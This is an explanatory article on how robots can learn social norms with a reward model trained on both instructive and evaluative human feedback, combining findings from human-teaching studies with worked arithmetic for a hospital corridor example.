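# Teaching machines social norms by instruction and evaluation: how a reward model learns from both

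## What is a social norm, and what does it mean to teach one with a reward model?

Social norms are the rules of conduct that members of a community expect each other to follow, such as waiting in line, keeping your voice down in a library, or knocking before you enter a patient's room. Robots that work among people need these rules too, but few are written down in a form that a programmer could copy. A robot can learn them from people, who can tell it what to do (instruction) or judge what it did (evaluation). Research on robot teaching has often assumed that a teacher does only one of these. Eric Rosen, Eric Hsiung, Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle at Brown University combined the two in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022). Their robot uses both kinds of feedback to learn a single reward model, which is an estimate of what its teacher wants.

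Suppose a hospital robot has to carry medication from a lift to a ward along one of three corridors, each with a different floor colour. The staff want deliveries to go through the white corridor. They tolerate the grey one, which runs past rooms where patients sleep. They forbid the red one, which is the shortest but runs past the operating theatres. The robot can see the colours and measure the distances, but it can't work out from them what the staff want.

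What it lacks is knowledge of a norm, in a fairly precise sense. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as a directive to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context. Two conditions apply: enough members of a community must demand of each other that they follow it, and enough of them must in fact follow it. In symbols, a norm N is a tuple

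N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

where S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the "deontic operator", which marks the action as one to do or one to avoid, and its subscript f is the force with which people demand this of each other. P is the prevalence, the extent to which the community actually complies. For the red corridor, S is the hospital's staff, C is a delivery from the lift to the ward, and A is entering the red corridor. P is high, because hardly anyone on a delivery goes that way. Malle and his co-authors favour a continuous scale for D_f, from −1 for the strongest prohibitions through 0 for permissions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions, so red would sit close to −1 and white well above 0.

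There is some evidence on where grey belongs. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle (2020) ran four studies in which English speakers ranked or rated words such as "required", "expected", "frowned upon" and "forbidden" by the strength of the norm they express. People agreed on the order well enough to yield five distinct grades of prescription and five of prohibition. One group also rated words of permission on a scale where −1 meant slightly discouraged and +1 slightly encouraged. "Permitted" came out at 0.41 and "tolerated" at −0.25. A tolerated corridor is therefore still permitted but leans towards prohibited, and a robot that treated grey the same as white would miss a distinction that the staff take for granted.

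The context C includes who is acting as well as where, so surgeons can walk the red corridor all day without breaking the norm. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that some norms apply only to certain people, such as leaders. It adds that a community's norms can be more or less fair and open to criticism. The tuple doesn't record whether a norm is fair, so a bad norm that people demand and follow still counts as a norm.

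People demand that others follow norms, but not that they share preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do demand that others queue for coffee. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, give an example that is harder to judge from observation alone. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. A robot that watched porters use the white corridor would have the same difficulty, since the porters might simply like the light. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) includes this distinction in a model of how people interpret each other's behaviour, treating norms as influences shared by everyone in a context and desires as influences specific to an individual.

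Values also differ from norms in that a value, such as honesty or loyalty, is an ideal that many different actions can serve, whereas a norm specifies an action in a context. "Respect the patients' rest" is a value. It may well be why the staff prefer white to grey, but it does not specify which corridor to use.

Scholars disagree about whether punishment belongs in the definition. Malle, Bello and Scheutz leave it out because a community might uphold a norm without ever having had to punish anyone. *NormGym* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can pick up norms from interaction, follows a different tradition, in which norms sort behaviour into permissible and impermissible, and social responses to violations sustain those norms. On this second view, a nurse's rebuke helps keep the red corridor off limits, while on the first it is only evidence of a demand that exists anyway.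 The difference matters little to a learner, because the rebuke is informative either way. The benchmark's 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so an agent cannot pass by recalling conventions it already knows. The corridor rules are similarly arbitrary, since another hospital could swap white and grey, and the robot would have to learn the rule afresh from the people there.

### Prescriptions and prohibitions

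Suppose a robot has to choose among three corridors. The prescription "Take the white corridor" tells it which one to use, while the prohibition "Keep out of the red corridor" leaves it with two and no reason to pick either. In a building with forty doors, one prohibition would leave thirty-nine. Malle and his colleagues at Brown argued in 2020 that any number of prohibitions may fail to tell an agent what to do, while a single prescription can be enough.

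The distinction between prescriptions and prohibitions affects how much work a learner has to do. For Malle, Bello and Scheutz, prescriptions give a robot its goals and prohibitions interrupt the pursuit of goals. Checking every path the robot considers against every prohibition could require an unmanageable amount of computation, so they suggest guiding the robot mostly by the prescriptions for the current context. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) also use prescriptions to reduce the work. Their agent learns from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory in certain states and must then take them, which considerably reduces what it still has to learn.

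Prohibitions are useful when a robot can't follow the prescription. If a bed blocks the white corridor, the robot needs to know that grey is tolerable and red is not. Prohibitions are also harder than prescriptions to learn from watching people, because complying with one usually produces no behaviour to observe. An empty red corridor looks the same whether the staff forbid it or just don't need it.

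People seem to think of prescriptions more readily than prohibitions. In the 2020 work, Malle and colleagues recruited 80 people online and showed each of them four of eight pictures of everyday scenes, including a library, a beach, a boardroom and a restaurant. Participants had up to 60 seconds per picture to type what one is "supposed to do here" or, in the other condition, what one is "not allowed to do here". They produced between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. The researchers then took the ten most frequently mentioned norms of each type for each scene. Of the 80 prescriptions in this pool, 70 appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

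A second experiment tested recognition by showing 100 people a scene and then 14 actions, one at a time. They pressed a key to say whether each action was something one should do there or, in the other condition, something one must not do. Seven actions came from the lists for that scene and seven from the lists for other scenes. Participants recognised a scene's prescriptions quickly and almost unanimously, but were slower and less reliable with prohibitions.

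*Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) describes both tasks more fully, including the 360 people recruited for the recognition task and an additional condition for permissions.

| Measure | Prescriptions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Norms listed per scene | 6.37 | 4.95 |
| Share of participants who listed the same norm (top ten norms) | 37% | 27% |
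| Top-ten norms unique to one scene | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| "Yes" to actions listed for the scene | 95% | 83% |
| "Yes" to actions listed for other scenes | 51% | 68% |
| Time to say "yes", actions listed for the scene | 1,087 ms | 1,522 ms |
| Time to say "yes", actions listed for other scenes | 1,330 ms | 1,374 ms |

People accepted a scene's own prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than prescriptions from elsewhere, which suggests that the picture had already brought them to mind. There was no such speedup for prohibitions. Responses to the scene's own prohibitions were even a little slower, which the researchers could not readily explain, but a replication then under way with new scenes did not show this reversal. The researchers explain the general pattern by arguing that it would be wasteful to think of everything one must not do in a place. Some beaches need a rule against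 nudity because others allow it, but no beach needs a rule against murder. On their account, a prohibition comes to mind when somebody considers the action.

It is unclear how far these findings carry over to a hospital. The basic difference between prescriptions and prohibitions seems solid for the kind of scene the group used. It held up in a replication of the listing task with 120 people per type of norm, which replaced "not allowed" with "forbidden", so the extra effort of processing a negation does not explain it. The claim that norms belong to single contexts is less certain, because people also said "yes" to about half of the prescriptions borrowed from other scenes. All eight scenes were ordinary public places, and the researchers concede that dangerous places may bring to mind more prohibitions and more agreement about them. A corridor beside an operating theatre could be one such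 place. In the 2020 work, the researchers also infer that people will teach a robot prescriptions more readily than prohibitions. This is plausible, but typing a list of norms for a picture is quite different from correcting a robot that is about to turn left.

### From norms to rewards

To get a norm into a robot, Rosen, Hsiung, Chi and Malle use the framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act so as to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as "at the lift, with medication". An *action* is something it can do there, such as entering the white corridor. A *policy* gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. A *reward function* attaches a number to each state or action. The agent wants a large total over time, and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards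 count, so that the total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ for the second, and so on.

For example, suppose that arriving at the ward earns a reward of 10 and γ is 0.9. The robot enters a corridor on its first step, then arrives on its second step if it takes red and on its fourth if it takes white or grey. If the corridors carry no reward, red is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and white or grey is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the robot takes the forbidden short cut through red. If entering white instead earns 1, entering grey earns −1 and entering red earns −4, the totals are 8.29 for white, 6.29 for grey and 5 for red. The robot then takes white, as the staff want, or grey if the bed blocks white.

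A low discount factor can prevent this. With γ at 0.3, the ward, three steps further on, adds only 0.27 to the value of entering grey, so entering grey is worth −0.73 and entering red −1. When white is blocked, the robot does best by staying at the lift, where it receives no reward and breaks no rule, while the patient waits for the medication. Researchers call an agent with a low discount factor *myopic*.

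In this example the numbers were given. A robot in a real hospital does not have them, and the nurse who teaches it may not have them in her head either. The *reward model* is the robot's estimate of the reward function that would account for what its teacher wants. It can be very small. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) used a simulated robot in a grid of 5 by 10 coloured cells, and its reward model had to learn one value for each of five colours. In other systems the reward model is a neural network with many weights, which takes in an image or a text and returns a number. In both cases, the teacher's feedback changes the weights, the weights determine the rewards, and the robot works out its policy from the rewards.

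Teaching a norm then means adjusting those weights until the resulting policy respects the norm. Much of the tuple has a counterpart in this setup. The context C becomes part of the state description, the action A is one of the robot's options, and the force D_f becomes the sign and size of a number. But the community S is reduced to whoever is giving feedback, and prevalence P has no obvious place. It is disputed whether what remains is still a norm, and Malle and colleagues had themselves argued in 2020 for using deontic force instead of reward as the common measure.

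A teacher can instruct the learner what to do or evaluate what it did, the two forms of feedback described in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023). A nurse who says "Take the white corridor" while the robot waits at the lift gives an instruction, because she names the right action for that state. If the robot has turned into the grey corridor and she says "That wasn't the best way to go", she gives an evaluation, which a robot can store as a number, perhaps −1. Hsiung and colleagues allow any real number, though some of their simulated teachers used only whole numbers from −2 to 2. The same learning rule adjusts the weights for both kinds of feedback.

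People can instruct a robot before it does anything, but they can only evaluate an action it has taken or proposed. To have the staff evaluate its use of the red corridor, the robot must either go down it or say that it plans to. For that reason, the Brown group's 2020 plan has the robot propose its actions first in a text-based game and later in virtual reality, where a wrong turn past the operating theatres would not disturb anyone.

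## Do people mix instruction and evaluation when they teach a robot norms?

When a robot proposes its actions, researchers can study which kind of feedback people choose to give it. Chi and Malle have run several such studies and reported the first in *Instruct or Evaluate* (2022), a five-page conference paper. According to Hsiung and colleagues' summary of these initial studies, participants trained an agent to act appropriately in a medical setting. Most combined instruction and evaluation, guided by the robot's performance and the impressions they had formed of it over time.

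In Chi and Malle's *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could instruct the robot or evaluate the actions it proposed, and 89.5% of them did both.

That is a share of teachers, so it doesn't show how much they used each method. Suppose a session has 15 trials, as in Chi and Malle's experiments on trust, and every teacher has an 86% chance of instructing on each trial and otherwise evaluates. The chance of instructing on all 15 is 0.86¹⁵, or about 10%. If a single use is enough to count, about 90% of these teachers would have used both methods, even though only a seventh of their feedback was evaluation. The 89.5% is therefore compatible with anything from an occasional evaluation to an even split. Showing that people switch between the methods for a reason would be better evidence that they need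 both.

### When teachers switch

Chi and Malle found that three things influenced the choice of method: the difficulty of the task, the robot's most recent action, and the accumulated evidence of its progress. In their poster of the same year, they added the teacher's emerging trust in the robot.

According to Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Chi and Malle found in 2023 that people instructed less often as the agents they taught made fewer inappropriate responses. Chi and Malle's abstracts don't give the direction of the effects of task difficulty and trust, which is hard to guess. A robot is more likely to go wrong on a hard task, which favours instruction. But the teacher may also be less sure of the right action, which favours evaluation, because it is easier to object to a bad proposal than to come up with a good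 one. Similarly, a nurse who trusts the robot might stop instructing it because it seems to manage without her, or might instruct it more because she expects it to follow her instructions.

Huang and her colleagues at Tufts University studied how a robot's errors affect teaching. They filmed a robot arm making salad. In two videos it correctly added lettuce or tomatoes to a bowl. In the other four it poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the tomatoes, spilled the onions or added dishwasher pods. Each participant saw all six videos in varying order, so the robot showed no learning progress for them to notice. This design comes close to isolating the effect of the robot's most recent behaviour.

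One group of 32 people taught by pressing buttons. For each video, they had to choose whether to evaluate with the buttons "good" and "bad" or instruct with six buttons for movements, such as "move to left" or "close gripper", and a seventh for "none". They tended to evaluate successes and instruct after errors. They also rated the robot's performance as worse when they instructed.

The buttons may explain some of this. After a success there is nothing to correct, so "good" is the obvious choice and the only instruction that fits is "none". After the robot fails to grip the tomatoes, a person can identify the mistake by pressing "close gripper", whereas pressing "bad" leaves the robot to work out what went wrong.

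The dishwasher pods were an exception. Participants rated this error the worst, at 4.34 on a scale where 5 meant "very poor", yet they used evaluation more often for it than for the other three. One of them explained that the problem was "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". Of the four errors, this one is the most like breaking a norm. No movement button could express the prohibition on getting detergent in food, so "bad" was the closest option. A nurse whose only instructions were "left", "right" and "forward" would have the same trouble explaining that the red corridor is off limits. The choice of method therefore seems to depend on whether the teacher has an instruction that would correct the error, as well as on how severe the error is.

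People can also instruct a robot by physically moving it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people at Yale to supervise a robot arm while it placed coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. They could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they saw fit. Each person supervised 64 attempts. Left alone, the arm would have failed on 75% of attempts for half of the participants and on 25% for the other half. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it followed preset paths.

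The arm also moved in one of three ways. *Predictable* motion took a short, efficient path. *Legible* motion exaggerated the arm's direction so that an observer could guess its target early, and *illegible* motion headed toward other targets first. With legible and predictable motion, people stepped in earlier when the robot was more competent. Wang and colleagues had expected them to step in later, because they would trust the more competent robot more.

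| Measure | Less competent robot (75% failures) | More competent robot (25% failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Time before the first correction, legible motion | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Time before the first correction, predictable motion | 14.3 s | 13.5 s |
| Share of the path still ahead at the correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
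| Share of the path still ahead at the correction, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a competent robot and step in as soon as something seems wrong, while they give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Legibility had no significant effect on how well people judged whether a correction was necessary, but with only ten participants per condition, the study could have missed a modest effect. The differences in timing may also be less certain than the statistics imply, because the analysis treated each person's corrections as independent.

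People were stricter with the more competent robot but still corrected it less often, which fits the finding that people instruct less as a robot improves. The rates in the table imply that people corrected the less competent robot on about 67% of attempts (0.75 × 0.887 + 0.25 × 0.020) and the more competent one on about 32% (0.25 × 0.972 + 0.75 × 0.098). The more competent robot made a third as many mistakes, and this outweighed the extra strictness.

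If people teaching norms instruct less towards the end of a session, they may have changed their strategy, or they may have fewer mistakes to respond to. But Chi and Malle list the latest action and the accumulated progress as separate influences, which suggests that progress matters in addition to the latest mistake.

Some learning methods treat a teacher's silence as approval. With the less competent robot, such a method would have recorded about one failure in nine as correct behaviour, because teachers did not correct those failures. A nurse who, out of patience, does not correct a new robot could therefore teach it that the grey corridor is fine.

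### Trust in the robot

Chi and Malle studied trust more directly in *People Dynamically Update Trust When Interactively Teaching Robots* (2023), in which 220 people taught a simulated robot over 15 trials and their trust in it changed as they taught. If trust influences the choice of method, as the poster indicates, its influence is hard to separate from that of performance, because a robot that keeps improving gains more trust and also needs less help.

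Teaching a robot may also change how much people trust it. *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* (Chi and Malle, 2024) tested this by randomly assigning participants either to teach a virtual robot interactively or to supervise it. The robot was again learning norms for a healthcare setting, and over 15 trials it went from making many mistakes to making almost none. Participants reported their trust during the session and how much of the improvement they attributed to their own training.

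The robot's early mistakes reduced the teachers' trust less than the supervisors'. The teachers also came to trust the robot more on additional tasks and took more of the credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly. But the experimenters controlled the robot's performance, so the teachers' feedback had not caused the improvement. People's belief that their teaching works is therefore poor evidence that it does. In a real hospital, a teacher with the same belief might stop instructing too early.

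The random assignment makes this good evidence that interactive teaching affects trust. The experiment compared teachers with supervisors, not instruction with evaluation, so it does not show whether the two methods affect trust differently. Chi and Malle later addressed that question in *Teaching Methods Shape Expectations, but Performance Determines Human Trust in Robot Learners* (2025). According to the title, trust depends on how well the robot performs, and the teaching method affects what people expect of it.

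Giving feedback doesn't always increase trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that users who were asked for feedback trusted a machine-learning system less and thought it less accurate. The gain in trust in Chi and Malle's experiments may thus be specific to teaching a robot, or to how they set up the teaching.

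### Should a robot accept both?

In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, the Brown group's case for combining instruction and evaluation starts from the finding that people naturally use both. This is a reasonable practical argument, because a robot that accepted only instructions could not use the evaluations that about nine in ten teachers gave when they had the chance, and those teachers would have to change how they teach.

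But the teachers in these studies had only two methods to choose from, instruction and evaluation. Their use of both does not show that two methods are enough, or that people would choose these two if they could teach as they liked. Huang and colleagues gave a second group of 30 people a text box instead of buttons. This group found it easier to communicate their thoughts than the button group did, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the interface to use. The text-box group wrote more after errors than after successes, which fits the pattern in the button group.

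People often wrote comments that were neither instruction nor evaluation. Many comments only pointed out what had gone wrong, such as "Dishwasher pods do not belong in this salad". This is closer to description, meaning feedback about which features of the world are good or bad, because it names no action for the robot to take and gives no score. Other people encouraged the robot after it had failed to grip the tomatoes, with comments such as "you'll get it next time". If a robot treated the friendly tone as a positive score, it would learn to repeat the failure, so a learner needs some account of what teachers mean by praise.

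Teachers also differ from one another. *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions* (2021), a qualitative study of ten people teaching a robot, compares two of them in detail and argues that robots need to adapt to individual teaching styles. Group averages can hide such differences. If some nurses mostly instruct and others mostly evaluate, a robot needs to handle both, even if no single nurse mixes them much. This is arguably a stronger reason to accept both than the 89.5% figure, because it doesn't depend on how often a given teacher switches.

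A larger gap is that the robots did not learn. Huang and colleagues showed recorded videos, Wang and colleagues used preset paths, and Chi and Malle controlled their robot's progress in the 2024 experiments. This made sense for studying teachers, because everyone in a condition faced the same learner. But the experiments could not show whether a robot learns norms better from a mixture than from one kind of feedback alone. People might choose evaluation because it takes less effort, even where an instruction would teach the robot more.

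Teachers might also behave differently with a robot that responds to them. If one instruction fixed a mistake that would otherwise take five evaluations to fix, many people would presumably stop evaluating such mistakes. A direct test would let people teach a robot that learns from their feedback. Some people could use both methods and others only one, and the researchers would compare how well the robots followed the norms.

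The evidence that people choose systematically between instruction and evaluation may matter more for the design of a learner than the evidence that they use both. Huang and colleagues point out that the choice of method can contain information about the teacher's strategy. A teacher who switches from giving movement instructions to saying "bad" may be signalling that the robot has misunderstood something more basic than where to move its arm. The simulated teachers that Hsiung and colleagues used to test their algorithm mixed the two methods at random, so their choices did not contain this information. The researchers expect that real teachers, who choose more systematically, may teach the robot better or faster.

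Systematic choices could also make learning harder. If people mostly evaluate successes and respond to errors with instructions, the robot will receive little criticism and have to learn what is forbidden largely from instructions. But it can't tell from "Take the white corridor" whether red is any worse than grey.

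## How can one reward model learn from both instruction and evaluation?

An instruction names an action, while an evaluation is a number, so a robot that learns from both needs a quantity that either can change. In the Brown group's method, that quantity is the probability that the robot takes a particular action in a particular state. The instruction "Take the white corridor" raises the probability that the robot enters the white corridor from the lift. Saying "Good" after the robot has entered it also raises that probability, and a complaint about the red corridor lowers the probability of entering the red one. The robot changes these probabilities by adjusting the weights of its reward model.

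The formulas come from a short conference report that Hsiung and colleagues presented in March 2022. Their later paper, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, treats a set of context-specific norms as one reward function and also uses a single likelihood-based algorithm. It adds a more abstract kind of feedback, in which teachers can say which rooms are acceptable to pass through instead of commenting on each move within a room.

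### From weights to a policy

Hsiung and colleagues write the reward model as R(φ(s); w). The *feature extractor* φ is a function that picks out properties of the state s, such as the robot's position or the type of room, and the weights w determine how much reward those properties carry. In their coloured grid, the robot received a colour's weight as reward each time it entered a cell of that colour. The hospital version needs a weight for each of the three corridors and one for the ward.

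With these rewards, the robot plans. It has a map, in the form of a transition model that gives the probability of reaching each state after each action, so it can work out where an action leads without trying it. Planning gives every action a in every state s a value Q(s, a), which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the robot can do next. Standard planning assumes that the robot will then do whatever is best. The Brown robot uses the *softmax Bellman operator*, which assumes that it will choose among all its options, taking better ones more often:

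Q(s, a) = R + γ Σ_b π(b | s′) Q(s′, b)

π(b | s′) = exp(τQ(s′, b)) / Σ_c exp(τQ(s′, c))

Here s′ is the state the action leads to. If an action can lead to several states, the robot averages over them. The inverse temperature τ sets how strongly the robot favours better options. At τ = 0 it chooses at random, and as τ grows it gets closer to always choosing the best. The robot updates its values by applying the first equation repeatedly, then uses their softmax as its policy.

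In the earlier example, the weights were 1 for white, −1 for grey, −4 for red and 10 for the ward. With γ at 0.9, the corridors were worth 8.29, 6.29 and 5. If τ is 1, the robot takes white on 85% of trips, grey on 12% and red on 3%. Even with the right weights, it would enter the forbidden red corridor about once in thirty trips. To measure what the robot had learned, Hsiung and colleagues used a version of the policy that always takes the action with the highest value, which removes these lapses.

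The softmax makes learning easier because small changes in the weights change the policy. Suppose the robot always took the best corridor. With the other weights as above, it would avoid red whether red's weight was −4 or −1, and would switch to red only when the weight rose above −0.71. Away from that threshold, a small change in the weight wouldn't affect behaviour, so the learner would have no signal for which way to adjust it. In *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, Neu (2012) writes that the main difficulty in learning rewards from an expert's behaviour is that the mapping from reward weights to policies is not smooth and is highly redundant. Redundancy here means that many sets of weights produce the same policy. Neu handled the lack of smoothness with subdifferentials, which extend derivatives to functions with kinks. A softmax planner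 has no kinks, but the redundancy remains.

With the softmax operator, raising the value of a poor option can lower the value of the situation, because the robot then chooses that option more often. If grey's value rises from 6.29 to 6.39, the value of being at the lift falls slightly, from 7.955 to 7.947. The operator also lacks a property that guarantees that standard planning converges on one answer. Song, Parr and Carin (2018) proved in *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator*, which the Brown group cites for the operator, that the values still stay within a bounded distance of the optimal ones. The bound is useful only if τ is fairly large. With three actions, γ at 0.9 and rewards of up to 10, it allows a shortfall of 1.5 when τ is 10 and of about 970 when τ is 1, even though no value can exceed 100.

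Song and colleagues also tested the operator on six Atari games, using it in place of the usual maximum in an existing learning algorithm. With τ at 1, scores improved on four games, but the average on Seaquest fell from 5,695 to 272. With τ at 10, the Seaquest average was 6,254. A grid of 50 coloured cells is a much easier planning problem than Seaquest, so this problem probably didn't affect the Brown results. Anyone using the method in a real building would still have to choose τ carefully.

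### From feedback back to the weights

When the teacher instructs, the robot stores the taught action a_f and the state s in a buffer B. It then looks for weights that maximise

L = Π π(a_f | s; w), taken over all pairs (a_f, s) in B

This is the likelihood that the robot, following its own policy, would do everything its teacher has told it to do. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with and has its maximum at the same weights.

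When the teacher instead gives an evaluation f of an action a, the robot adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −f · log π(a | s; w)

Reducing this loss makes the action more probable if f is positive and less probable if f is negative. An f of 0 changes nothing. Hsiung and colleagues call the formula a *pseudo-loss*. Its gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, moves the weights in the right direction, but its value doesn't measure how wrong the robot is.

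In this formula, f is a multiplier, not a target. Suppose a nurse rates the grey corridor at −0.25, in line with how English speakers rate the word "tolerated". Every such rating lowers grey's weight a little further, even past −0.25, by a quarter as much as a rating of −1 would in the same situation. The strength of a norm therefore affects how quickly the robot learns it, and affects the final weight only indirectly.

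Both formulas contain the logarithm of π(a | s; w), which is why a single learning rule can handle both kinds of feedback. With τ at 1, the gradient of that logarithm is

∇ log π(a | s) = ∇Q(s, a) − Σ_b π(b | s) ∇Q(s, b)

where ∇Q(s, a) lists how much the value of action a would rise if each weight rose slightly. The formula compares the action that received the feedback with the average of all the options, counting each by its current probability. After an instruction the robot moves its weights in the direction of this gradient, and after an evaluation it multiplies the gradient by f first.

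To find ∇Q, the robot has to work backwards through its own planning. Each round of planning consists of sums, products and exponentials, so software can record the whole calculation as a graph and apply the chain rule from the policy back to the weights. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sui and Burdick, 2017) solved the same problem with two smooth approximations of the maximum and a procedure for computing the gradient of Q. A related paper from the same year, *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, builds up the gradients round by round, much as planning builds up the values. Once the Brown robot has changed its weights, it plans again, acts on the new policy and waits for the next comment.

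The half of the algorithm that handles instruction closely resembles an earlier method for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) proposed that method in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*. It also plans with a softmax-weighted average, turns the values into a softmax policy and adjusts the weights to make an expert's actions as probable as possible. In tests on a 16 by 16 grid where each move had a 30% chance of going astray, it earned more reward than the six methods compared with it when given 30 or more example paths. This is good evidence that the objective works for instruction alone, at least when the teacher is a simulated expert that acts optimally. Hsiung and colleagues added the evaluation formula. They also let the teacher comment on one action at a time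 while the robot learns, whereas the earlier method starts from a set of complete paths.

### The three corridors, one comment at a time

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a robot that knows nothing and doesn't look ahead. Its weights all start at 0, its discount factor is 0, and its step size is 1, so it adds the gradient to its weights unscaled. Each corridor's value is then equal to its weight, and the robot initially chooses each corridor a third of the time. The gradient for the corridor that receives the comment is 1 minus its current probability, and the gradient for each of the others is the negative of its current probability.

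If the nurse says "Take the white corridor", white's weight rises by 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, while grey's and red's each fall by 1/3. If she instead rates a trip through red at −1, the robot reverses the signs, so red's weight falls by 2/3 and the other two weights each rise by 1/3.

| Feedback | Weights (white, grey, red) | Probabilities (white, grey, red) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
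| Instruction: white | +0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 58%, 21%, 21% |
| Evaluation: red at −1 | +0.33, +0.33, −0.67 | 42%, 42%, 16% |
| Instruction, then evaluation | +1.24, −0.12, −1.12 | 74%, 19%, 7% |

After the instruction alone, the robot prefers white but treats grey and red as equals, however often the nurse repeats the instruction. After the criticism alone, it avoids red but has no preference between white and grey. One comment of each kind is enough to rank the corridors as the staff want. If the criticism comes first, the probabilities are 65% for white, 24% for grey and 11% for red, so the order of the comments changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

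### Praise and repeated criticism

The formulas have two further consequences, which Hsiung and colleagues don't discuss. They follow from the algebra and have not come from an experiment.

An evaluation of +1 produces exactly the same update as an instruction to take that action. When f is 1, the evaluation loss becomes −log π(a | s), which is also the loss from a single instruction. Saying "Good" after the robot has entered the white corridor therefore has the same effect on a single update as saying "Take the white corridor" beforehand. However, the instruction stays in the buffer and counts in later updates, whereas the evaluation formula refers only to the current action.

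Instruction and evaluation differ in who picks the action. A nurse who instructs can name the white corridor on the first trip. A nurse who only praises has to wait until the robot happens to enter it, which takes three trips on average with three corridors and forty trips with forty doors, if the robot starts by choosing at random. Huang and colleagues found that people tend to evaluate successes and instruct after errors. With this algorithm, a teacher who did this consistently, giving +1 for every success, would make the right action more probable each time, just as if they had instructed throughout. Criticism, unlike a single instruction, makes one action less probable without singling out a replacement.

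The other consequence is that repeating a comment changes how far it moves a weight. An instruction to take white raises white's weight by 1 minus the probability of white, so the step shrinks towards 0 as the robot chooses white more reliably. Criticism of red at −1 lowers red's weight by 1 minus the probability of red, so the step grows towards 1 as red becomes rare. The table continues the example above, again starting from weights of 0, with the same comment repeated.

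| Number of identical comments | White after instructions: weight (probability) | Red after criticism: weight (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 (58%) | −0.67 (16%) |
| 2 | 1.09 (72%) | −1.51 (5%) |
| 3 | 1.37 (80%) | −2.46 (1%) |
| 5 | 1.73 (87%) | −4.45 (0.06%) |
| 10 | 2.22 (93%) | −9.45 (below 0.0001%) |

The loss for an instruction approaches 0 as the robot becomes certain to obey, and can't go lower. The loss for a criticism has no lower limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls indefinitely as the probability nears 0. Training can therefore always reduce this loss by making the robot less likely to enter red, even if it rarely does so already.

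In ordinary use this problem partly corrects itself, because people can only evaluate what the robot does or proposes. After two criticisms the robot takes red about once in 20 trips, after three about once in 81, and after four about once in 354. A nurse who criticises every visit to red would need years to reach ten criticisms. The problem is more serious if a designer stores and replays old criticisms, or if the robot proposes actions at random to learn what people think of them. Red's weight would then depend largely on how often people had complained about it. The grey corridor could end up with a lower weight after ten mild complaints about noise than red would after a single shocked complaint.

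This may sometimes be reasonable. Ten complaints about the same corridor are some evidence that people care about it, and a very low weight keeps the robot out of red even when it is in a hurry. But the robot might then avoid red even in an evacuation, and it would need many positive comments to recover from a run of mistaken criticism. A designer who wanted criticism to fade could read "not red" as an instruction to take any other corridor and maximise log(1 − π(red | lift)). The step for red would then equal its current probability, so the first criticism would lower its weight by 1/3 instead of 2/3, and each later one would lower it by less.

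### How planning spreads a comment

A complaint about one red corridor makes the robot avoid every red cell on the map, because all red cells share the same weight. With the discount factor at 0, a comment made at the lift affects only choices in which the robot's next step is into one of the corridors. With a discount factor above 0, the robot plans ahead, so the comment also affects choices it makes several steps earlier.

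Suppose the robot collects medication in a basement pharmacy, where it can take an east lift that opens onto a red corridor or a west lift that opens onto a white one. Nobody has ever commented on the lifts, but the nurse's one criticism of red, made upstairs, has left the robot with weights of +1/3 for white and −2/3 for red. If the robot doesn't look ahead, both lifts are worth 0 and it picks each half of the time. If it plans with γ at 0.9, the east lift is worth −0.6 and the west lift 0.3, so the nurse's criticism leads it to take the east lift on only 29% of trips.

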